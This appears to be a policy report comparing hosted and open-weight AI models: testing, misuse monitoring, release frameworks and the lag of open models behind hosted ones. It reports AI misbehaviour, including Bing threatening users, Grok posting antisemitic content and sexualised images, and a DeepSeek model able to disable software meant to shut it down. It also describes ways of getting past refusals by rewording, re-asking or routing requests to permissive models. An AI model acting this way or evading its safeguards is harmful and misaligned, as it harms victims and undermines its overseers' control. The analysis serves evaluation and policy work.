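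Unannounced updates affect everyone who relies on an old test. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell API access to their own models. All nine gave their models version names, but only two published a list showing which version a general name currently pointed to. Over 19 months, DeepSeek's API served a succession of different models under the name "deepseek-chat". Seven of the companies also ran a chatbot, and none disclosed exactly which version was answering.

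Most of the nine published detailed safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to check that the model they reached was the one the company had tested. Such a check is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each one with a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the model hasn't changed. Anyone who has downloaded a model can calculate such a code themselves.

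Contracts are also an obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that restrict comparative testing or could plausibly be read as restricting it. A university that publishes a comparison of chatbots may therefore be taking a legal risk, although companies seem unlikely to take legal action against academics for it.

### Preparing for what models can do

The argument for exposure starts with fraudsters, who will try another chatbot if one refuses to write a scam, or download a model that refuses less. A bank should therefore prepare for what the available models can do, whatever its own provider permits. Open weights help because anybody with suitable hardware can run the model without a provider's filters and instructions, and publish what they find.

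Tse and colleagues go further in the framework that Z.ai co-wrote. They argue that a developer should judge an open-weight model by what a skilled, well-funded group could make it do with further training, because somebody may do that training and share the result. They would judge a hosted model by how it behaves in the provider's product. But hosted products can also surprise their developers. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* argues that developers underestimate these products' risks unless they test versions of the models specially trained for a dangerous task.

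Whether an institution should look at a filtered product or an unfiltered model depends on what it has to decide. A school choosing a homework assistant needs to know how the product behaves with its filters on. A health ministry planning for cyberattacks on hospitals needs to know what attackers' models can do, and a filtered product is a poor guide to that.

### The US government's test of GLM-5.2

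On 16 June 2026, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used after its break-in. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, finished evaluating it on 8 July and published the results on 17 July. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so it did not need Z.ai's service or permission. To check that it had set the model up correctly, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's reported scores.

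CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) corrected the developer's account of the model. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had written and kept private so that no developer could train on it. Z.ai had reported no results for hacking ability or refusals.

CAISI tested models' hacking ability on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Each model had to turn each flaw into a working attack, and earned credit for every stage it reached. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available credit, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. Across all its hacking tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

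How often GLM-5.2 refused depended on how CAISI asked. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI added publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused on ten of the browser tasks, which involve real attack work without any stated bad intention. This probably explains why SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking tasks. A government office that had tried only a few obviously criminal requests would have been wrongly reassured, even if it had the weights.

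GLM-5.2 also answered a larger number of sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so they are better evidence that the model will answer such questions than that it can help the people asking.

This is useful to anyone who defends a network. In July a hospital could read that a model nobody can withdraw was able to do part of the work of attacking a browser its staff use every day. However, CAISI tested the model with its trained refusals in place, so it described its misuse findings as a lower bound. It did not run the kind of worst-case test that Tse and colleagues recommend. The assessment also contains no advice on what a hospital or a software company should do differently.

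Results like these can come from hosted models as well as open weights. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the filters that ordinary customers face. A government body can evidently get such access. A university in Brazil or a newspaper in Kenya probably can't, but either could repeat CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 if it rented enough computing power.

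### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI ran a worst-case test. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of open models usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, although a determined attacker would modify that version. They considered an attacker with expert staff and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but not enough to build such a model from scratch. They then made versions of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused requests and were trained to perform as well as possible in biology or hacking.

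A refusal can completely hide an ability. On a test of long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored higher than human experts. On another test, which involved finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, the altered version scored well below the experts, so its abilities were limited even when it did not refuse.

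OpenAI wanted to know whether releasing the weights of gpt-oss would add to existing dangers. The altered gpt-oss did slightly better than o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, on one of four biology tests and worse on the other three. It was also worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for "High" risk, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. Compared with open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, the altered gpt-oss was usually the best at biology, but not by much. OpenAI concluded that releasing the weights would add little danger, and released them.

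The comparison was incomplete because OpenAI had not altered the other open-weight models in the same way. Their scores probably understated their worst cases, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Once published, gpt-oss also became part of the baseline for the next release.

OpenAI asked outsiders to check its method. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine, including five of the six that METR considered urgent. It did not adopt the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for what counts as "High" capability. OpenAI said it had internal thresholds for biology but did not disclose them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its review to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI had METR remove one reference to an unpublished draft, though METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

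OpenAI did all this before releasing the weights, and it could test any of its hosted models the same way. But its plan to publish gpt-oss gave it a strong reason to test that model, since it could not recall the weights afterwards. Outsiders can now repeat the tests on gpt-oss, but not on the version of o3 with refusals removed that OpenAI used for comparison.

### Bing and Grok

Far more people have seen AI misbehave in hosted products than have read a technical evaluation. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine for people who had joined a waiting list. In long conversations, its replies could become hostile or infatuated. It threatened a student who had published its hidden instructions, and it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose's account reached readers around the world.

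On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each. The limit worked at once, but it also hid the problem, because the model had not necessarily changed and someone who first used the chatbot in March could not see how it behaved after an hour. Microsoft revealed in March that Bing had been running on a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had just announced. The public had seen some of GPT-4's behaviour five weeks before it knew the model existed.

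Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's hidden instructions and began publishing them. In July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and traced the posts to instructions that had been active for 16 hours, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. It said the underlying model was not the cause.

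If xAI's explanation was right, the July posts taught people more about the company's instructions to Grok than about how the model would behave without them. Readers of X could not have worked this out from the posts alone. Outsiders could see from the published instructions that xAI had recently told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims and had then deleted that line. The public could therefore check part of the explanation without the weights, but had to trust xAI for the rest.

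At the end of December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs other people had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

| Episode | Audience | Harm | Correction | Institutional response |
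|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | Early testers, then newspaper readers worldwide | Distressing or threatening messages to a few users | Limit on conversations ten days after launch | Mostly from Microsoft itself and the press |
| Grok, July 2025 | Users of X | Public praise of Hitler and abuse of Jews | xAI withdrew the instructions within a day and deleted posts | A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content, and Poland said it would complain to the European Commission |
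| Grok, January 2026 | Users of X | Sexual images of real people, including children | Limited to paying users on 9 January, with a wider block announced on the 14th | Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, the EU and California opened investigations |

Hosting made the January episode both worse and easier to stop. Grok was built into a network with hundreds of millions of users, so anyone could make such an image in seconds and publish it under the victim's own post. But regulators also knew which company to pursue, and that company could change the product for everybody. xAI still took about two weeks to do so, much longer than it took to make the July correction, although it had the same power to act. As with the flattering version of GPT-4o, the provider's control helped only to the extent that the provider was willing to use it.

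Governments responded most strongly to the episode with the most victims. Bing's threats led to newspaper columns. After the images came out, there were investigations, and the British government rushed to bring into force a law Parliament had passed the year before, which made it an offence to create intimate images of adults without their consent.

### When exposure is the harm

A woman whose undressed image has spread across X gains nothing when lawmakers come to understand the technology better. For harms like hers, "letting society learn" means using people as the lesson without asking them. This objection applies to Bing and Grok at least as much as to open weights, but open weights add another problem. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that people who make sexual images of children prefer open models because they can work offline, where there are few opportunities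 to moderate what they produce. The public then learns nothing from the victims' suffering, at least until investigators find the images.

Investigators sometimes find AI-made images of child sexual abuse even without a mass scandal on a social network. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, reported on AI-made images in 2023, and in early 2025 the British government announced plans to ban tools designed to make them.

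Demonstrations are another way to learn without anyone being harmed. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards how to make poliovirus for a pandemic, and the model answered. A lawmaker who watches this will remember it longer than a table of refusal rates. But the demonstration proves only that the model answered. Biologists would have to judge whether the answer would help anyone, and a frightening demonstration can push a government to prepare for the wrong danger.

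### Who looks, and who measures

Few people ever encounter a model without safeguards. A person who downloads GLM-5.2 still gets its trained refusals, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove them. Others can download a model that somebody else has already altered to remove its safeguards. Casper counted about 7,000 of these on Hugging Face, but that number is weak evidence of how many people use them or for what. Such models have given the general public much less experience of AI's behaviour than Bing and Grok have.

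A small audience could be enough if it included people who measure what they see and tell everyone else, as CAISI did. This happens less often than advocates of exposure assume. The RAND review *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to the particular risks of open-weight models and examined 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

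Chinese companies, which publish many of the best open-weight models, disclose few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 open and closed models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. It found a published safety result for the specific model in only 31 cases, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine of the 31 models had a result by the day of release. The companies may have run other tests privately, but a hospital can't use unpublished results to prepare.

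A handful of outside groups fill some of the gap, though they have a great many models to test. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese safety group found in October that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier ones but could still disable software meant to shut it down. AISI has also tested open models and found that their safeguards hardly impeded its work.

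Hosted providers tend to publish more results, but outsiders can't fully check them. Anyone can check an open-weight model, though often there is no published result to check. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that openness can undermine safety where nobody has the means to monitor models, evaluate them and respond to misuse. Releasing more weights would not supply those means, but funding testers might.

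Governments could also require tests. The US government's voluntary review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight ones, and MacCarthy wants it to include them. Critics reply that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because attackers will remove them. He answers that safeguards on closed models can fail too, which is true but doesn't fully answer the objection. A better answer is that a review can also measure what a model is able to do. If a model can attack browsers, that still matters after its safeguards are removed, and browser makers would rather know before the release than three weeks after.

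Z.ai has moved in this direction. It published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. With GLM-5.3, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access through its API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

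## Which means of adapting are lost when weights are released?

Z.ai finished testing GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, while it could still withhold them. While the service runs, a company that hosts a model can keep correcting it and deal with people who misuse it. The table compares the positions of a host and a publisher of weights. It draws partly on the framework by Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, in which Tse and colleagues list what a developer loses when it releases weights.

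| Task | A host | A publisher of weights |
|---|---|---|
| See misuse | Can search its own records for suspicious requests | Sees nothing on other people's machines and has to hear of misuse from victims or investigators |
| Stop a user | Can close the account | Can only ask a website or the police to act |
| Repair a flaw | Changes the model for everyone at once | Offers a corrected version, which users may ignore |
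| Withdraw the model | Switches it off | Can stop offering downloads, but existing copies keep working |
| Mark AI-made content | Can add a hidden mark to everything the model produces | Can build in a mark, but users can get rid of it |

Flaws are especially difficult to repair when many products depend on one model. A clinic's chatbot may run on a model that one supplier downloaded and adapted, and that a second supplier then adapted further. If the original developer corrects a flaw, the clinic may never hear of the fix.

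A publisher can make up for some of these losses by doing more before release. Tse and colleagues consider leaving dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences now available. It is far harder to teach harmful skills later to models trained this way than to models corrected after training, and they do no worse at unrelated tasks. However, a user can supply the missing information in a prompt. Researchers are also trying to confine risky abilities to a separate part of the model that the publisher would withhold, but they have shown this only on a small scale. Both methods work only for dangers that the developer foresaw, so they would not have helped with GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI recognised only after launch.

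### From a banned account to a public warning

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how a host deals with misuse. The company's investigators look for suspicious activity and work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who it was. They ban the accounts and use what they learn to improve the safeguards. This work protects one company's service, and it helps other people only when the company shares what it found.

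In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that they had disrupted five government-linked groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups had used its models to translate technical papers, find errors in code, draft text for phishing emails and read up on subjects such as satellite communications. OpenAI closed their accounts and concluded that the models gave them little beyond what ordinary tools already offered. A security manager with a small budget could therefore reasonably keep spending it on ordinary defences.

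Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated much of the attack, while people chose the targets and looked through what they had stolen. One group, which Anthropic links to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer recognised it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Defenders can learn from this case that blocking a known piece of malware now gains them less time than it used to.

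Some of the published information has a more immediate use. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 dating apps. In two weeks, these invented people chatted with at least 25,000 real users. Anthropic published names of the apps and the web addresses behind them, and told Apple and Google how the studio had got the apps past app-store checks. No single conversation revealed the fraud, because the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot.

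A host can also look for trends. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 based on the danger the user posed, how much the model could contribute, and the harm that resulted or could have. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Most users wanted help building attack tools. Only 54 used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network, but this was the strongest sign of a high-risk user.

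Anthropic adjusted its filters and probes accordingly, and shared some of the results with the telecoms company Verizon for its annual report on data breaches. The rise in risk is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic devised the score itself and studied only accounts it had enough information about. Guru and colleagues also accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. OpenAI and Anthropic offer no evidence of how many companies changed their defences after reading such reports.

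Some of this information would have come out without a host, because a security company can study an attack from the victim's side whichever model the attacker used. In July, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft described how the Russian group attacked people through hotel wifi. Defenders can still see an attack from a locally run model once it reaches their network. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a warning that an attacker who runs GLM-5.2 locally has "zero visibility to any provider or defender", which is true of the provider but too strong about defenders. Without a host, defenders do lose the chance of a warning while the attacker is still preparing, and most of the evidence about what AI contributed.

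### What a host does not see

A host sees only its own users, and only while they use its service. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning an online campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

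OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the company's investigators then traced the campaign's hashtag to posts on several sites. Almost none of the posts had attracted attention. The user's other reports mentioned hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and copies of DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operation's own machines. OpenAI knew the operation was running those models only because the user kept returning to ChatGPT for help with paperwork.

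Banned users can return or go elsewhere. In May 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude in countries Anthropic does not serve. The operator was back within days, and later changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. The platform had also used a service that kept no records of its customers' requests. Hospitals have good reasons to want such a service, but the lack of records removes much of what a host would need to detect misuse. In another case, a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

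Hosted safeguards also fail while the host is still in control. Lawfare describes a hacker with little apparent expertise who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and met very little resistance because he worded his requests in the right way. He could now get the same level of automation from Qwen 3.6 on his own machine. According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), underground markets sell customised models and hacking services that use AI, so criminals don't need to set up a model themselves.

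Nobody can count how much misuse has moved to downloaded models. OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* reports that the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 found that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, though DeepSeek's were popular. Researchers sometimes learn more by luck. Breached.company reports that an attacker's AI agent accidentally published his files on the internet, including target lists and attack logs, which allowed Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, to discover his largely automated hacking campaign using DeepSeek. He may have been using DeepSeek through an API, in which case a host could have seen the attacks too.

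People with access to open weights do not always use them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts attacking American data centres and tariffs. Chinese open-weight models were available, and OpenAI could not determine why the groups chose ChatGPT instead. Publishing weights therefore leaves hosts able to see less of how people use AI, but they can still see some of it.

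Outsiders can do little to check what hosts report. For *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (2024), Bateman, Baer and colleagues brought together experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. The experts agreed that the harm from releasing weights can be irreversible and very hard to monitor. But they also called hosts' own monitoring immature, uneven and opaque, which made it hard to tell how often hosting had a real advantage.

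Outsiders still can't verify much of what hosts report. Anyone can search for the hashtag that OpenAI named, but nobody outside Anthropic can verify its accounts of biological research, because it withheld the names of the institutions and countries to protect scientists who may have meant no harm. Hosts also choose what to publish. OpenAI's June report covers campaigns that partly targeted OpenAI. Anthropic's September report has a long section on Chinese competitors that Anthropic accuses of secretly training their models on Claude's answers. The report attributes more than three million exchanges in ten days to Z.ai. These accusations may well be right, but they also serve Anthropic's interests. An independent auditor with access to a sample of banned accounts could check some of these claims without publishing anyone's conversations.

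### The letter of July 2026 and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026 the American press reported that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta, Google and OpenAI.

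The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many teams working with open models can find and repair more flaws. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few providers means one failure affects many people.

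Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban in a reply that Anthropic published within days. He wrote that a ban would do nothing about misuse, because the people who plan attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good and agreed that they increase competition and give customers more control. But he denied that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. He wants governments to require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and thinks this would work only if China took part.

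The signatories wrote that open models help defenders. Amodei rejects the stronger claim that open models help defenders more than they help attackers, which the signatories did not make. But their case against restrictions depends on something like that claim, since a release that helped defenders a little and attackers a lot would leave society worse off.

Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that a company's source of income helps to predict its position. NVIDIA sells chips to everyone who trains or runs a model, so it benefits from having more models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open competitors threaten that income. The company was also preparing to go public. Amodei's other proposals, to keep advanced chips from China and stop the copying of American models, would hold back some of those competitors too.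 OpenAI and Google fit this pattern less well, because they also sell mostly closed models but signed the letter. However, signing required little of them, since the letter does not commit them to publishing anything.

### Cyberattacks

The signatories are right that defenders need good models, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused to read its logs. But vetted access to hosted models can meet much of that need.

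A software repair works against every attacker, whatever model the attacker uses, but it takes time to make and install. Suppose a new open-weight model can find a flaw in the booking software that thousands of clinics use. The software's maker downloads the model on the first day, finds the flaw and needs two weeks to repair it. The clinics take another four weeks to install the repair. A criminal who also downloaded the model on the first day has six weeks to attack them. If the maker had been able to use the model through a host six weeks before the weights came out, the clinics would have installed the repair by the time the criminal could download the model.

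The numbers are invented, and real delays can be much longer, as Project Glasswing's backlog of unrepaired flaws shows. If attackers and defenders get the same model on the same day, attackers therefore have the advantage at first, because they need only one clinic that has not installed the repair.

This supports offering a model to defenders before publishing its weights, but not withholding the weights forever. The case for delay is also weaker for routine attacks. If Lawfare is right that these attacks no longer require a leading model, attackers can already download what they need, and releasing another model of similar ability adds little to what they can do.

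### Biology

Amodei chose biology as his example because he thinks the imbalance could be far greater there. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while the defence would take years. He points to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines. Regulators authorised the first of these vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, which was unusually fast, but factories and health services needed much longer to protect most of the world.

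Open weights would help defenders less against a disease than they do in software, so the signatories' argument about many teams finding and repairing flaws doesn't apply well. A model might help scientists design a vaccine sooner, but clinical trials would still take time and people would still have to be vaccinated. Vaccine researchers also usually work for institutions that a host can verify, so many could use a hosted model with fewer restrictions.

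Amodei's claim about attackers is less certain. Someone with a model's advice still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and Amodei gives no evidence that any existing model removes those obstacles. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous research. It no longer has enough evidence to say the same of its newest models, so it restricts them more.

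The five biological cases in Anthropic's September report show some of what hosting achieves. One researcher was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, which could help someone predict or cause a pandemic. Anthropic's filters limited him to its weakest models, which mostly gave clerical help. In another case, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed this because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

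Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot distinguish good purposes from bad in technical biology work, and that advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only to trusted users. A company that hosts its model can set up a programme for trusted users, though an imperfect one, because banned users often return. A developer that releases weights can check who downloads them, but it can't control the copies those people pass on.

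OpenAI accepted in 2024 that safeguards might not be enough for a downloadable model with severe risks. Making the release of such a model safer might then depend on defences outside it, such as DNA screening and public health systems that spot new outbreaks sooner, which take a long time to build. If a published model turned out to be more dangerous than its tests had suggested, the maker of the clinics' booking software might strengthen its defences within weeks, but a health service could not. Losing the ability to recall a model is therefore much worse in biology than in software.

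### Resilience as a condition of release

Tse and colleagues published a framework in November 2026 for deciding whether to release a model. A developer using it considers four things together: where and under what controls people will run the model, who might cause harm with it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could withstand the harm and recover (societal resilience). Under the framework, release is unacceptable when the danger from the first three exceeds what society can absorb.

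The same model could be too dangerous to publish today but acceptable in three years if laboratories began screening DNA orders in the meantime. Bernardi and colleagues argued in 2024 that a society better able to cope with misuse could safely publish more. Tse and colleagues turn that idea into a test a developer is supposed to apply before each release.

Suppose two models are equally good at finding flaws in hospital software, but one is hosted and the other is downloadable. The host can filter requests, ban an abuser and withdraw the model if its tests missed something. The downloadable model reaches beginners, skilled programmers, professional teams and governments all at once, and its publisher cannot exclude any of them. Tse and colleagues therefore treat the downloadable model as dangerous at a lower level of ability. They also point out that tests can make a model's safeguards seem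 more durable than they are, which is another reason to leave a wide margin for error.

The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can fully publish a model in the green zone. It should restrict or stage the release of a model in the yellow zone, perhaps by offering an API while it decides about the weights, and suspend the release of a model in the red zone. If a developer publishes a model's weights and the model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can no longer suspend the release, and other people have to limit the damage.

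Tse and colleagues give no numbers for resilience and ask for an overall judgement, which the developer would normally make about its own product. Z.ai, which helped to write the framework, competes partly by publishing strong models quickly. Tse and colleagues also write of the "receiving society" as if there were only one, but published weights reach countries whether or not they screen DNA orders. A developer that judged by the least prepared country might never publish a capable model, while one that judged by its own country would expose others to a risk they had not accepted.

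Publishing weights can also increase resilience by giving defenders tools they can adapt and run without a provider. Tse and colleagues count this in favour of release, but only if defences improve and spread faster than open models become more capable and reach attackers. To judge that, a developer would need to know how people were using its model, which it can't see directly once the weights are out. Tse and colleagues suggest several substitutes, including watching how people abuse comparable hosted models. Z.ai would then depend partly on threat reports from companies such as Anthropic.

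## How long is the gap between a hosted capability and its open equivalent?

Reports on the misuse of hosted models help people prepare for open models only if those models take some time to gain the same abilities. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this delay the adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was replying to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep the most dangerous AI abilities away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. She shares their worry about attacks, but thinks that trying to keep such abilities scarce forever would fail and would take away a good deal of people's freedom.

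### Why the buffer runs out

Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but matching what an older model could do gets cheaper, because chips improve and developers find more efficient methods. Toner writes that a job that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She therefore separates two aims a government might have. To know how close anyone is to AGI, it can watch the few companies with enormous data centres. To stop AI from helping a novice make smallpox in a garage, it has to hold back a fixed level of ability, which more people can reach each year.

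She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner would use the delay to prepare. The best models show what criminals will soon be able to do. Governments could therefore help power and water companies rework their security, and could plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. They could also screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring to protect against biological attacks. She offers these as sketches, not expert advice.

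Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open version, which Toner supports for limited periods, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting an ability earlier. Toner counts the buffer from when people can clearly foresee the danger, which may be before any product has the ability. She thought it had already started for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so. A hosted product is therefore only one possible warning, though a hospital manager may find it more convincing than a forecast.

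Toner doesn't promise that this will work. If AI improves very fast, several new threats could arrive within a few years, perhaps during an economic or political crisis, and she doesn't "particularly like our chances" in that case. Even a single threat might leave too little time, or require changes that are too hard to make. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. She also excludes the danger of losing control of AI itself. People have no experience of living with machines more capable than they are, though they have long dealt with the misuse of new tools.

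### What the measurements cover

The buffer can't be observed directly, so researchers usually estimate it by taking an open-weight model, finding the earliest hosted model that does about as well on the same tests, and counting the months between the two. The table combines results from AISI, Epoch AI's list *Open-weight models*, and NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress, and NIST is the US standards agency that includes CAISI.

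| Measured by | Skill | Open models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | The most capable | 3 on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | The most capable since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
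| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Following furniture assembly in photographs | Several | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

AISI's figures for July come from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as breaking weak encryption or working out what an unfamiliar program does. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight usually require someone with at least ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched the best hosted models from four months earlier, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

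In the second test, a model has to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines by completing 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a hosted model that was seven months older and not among the leaders in hacking even when it was new. So the gap of "4 to 7 months" applies to the best open model, and others can be further behind.

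AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and they contain no defenders or alarms. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although repetition doesn't help much if the model keeps getting stuck at the same step. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. So by the time a capability is available in an open model, it may also be affordable for people who couldn't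 have paid for the hosted one.

Epoch AI's general figures come from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average gap at 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores are rather uncertain. Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6 with a likely range of 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's score of 158. The increase in the estimated lag from three months to four since October 2025 may therefore mean little.

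In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 matched the best hosted models from 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch AI's separate hacking index. Epoch AI used different tests and a newer model than AISI did in July, so this result doesn't show that the gap has grown since then.

Some of these figures may understate the gap. An independent analysis of 17 benchmarks found open models 4 to 6 months behind where the questions were public, but 8 to 10 months behind where they were private. It set several score thresholds on each benchmark and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model crossing it. DeepSeek R1, for example, crossed several in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had crossed 4.3 months earlier. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably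 a better guide to real work. But they may slightly exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosts that promise not to keep the private questions, and some of those hosts run the models badly.

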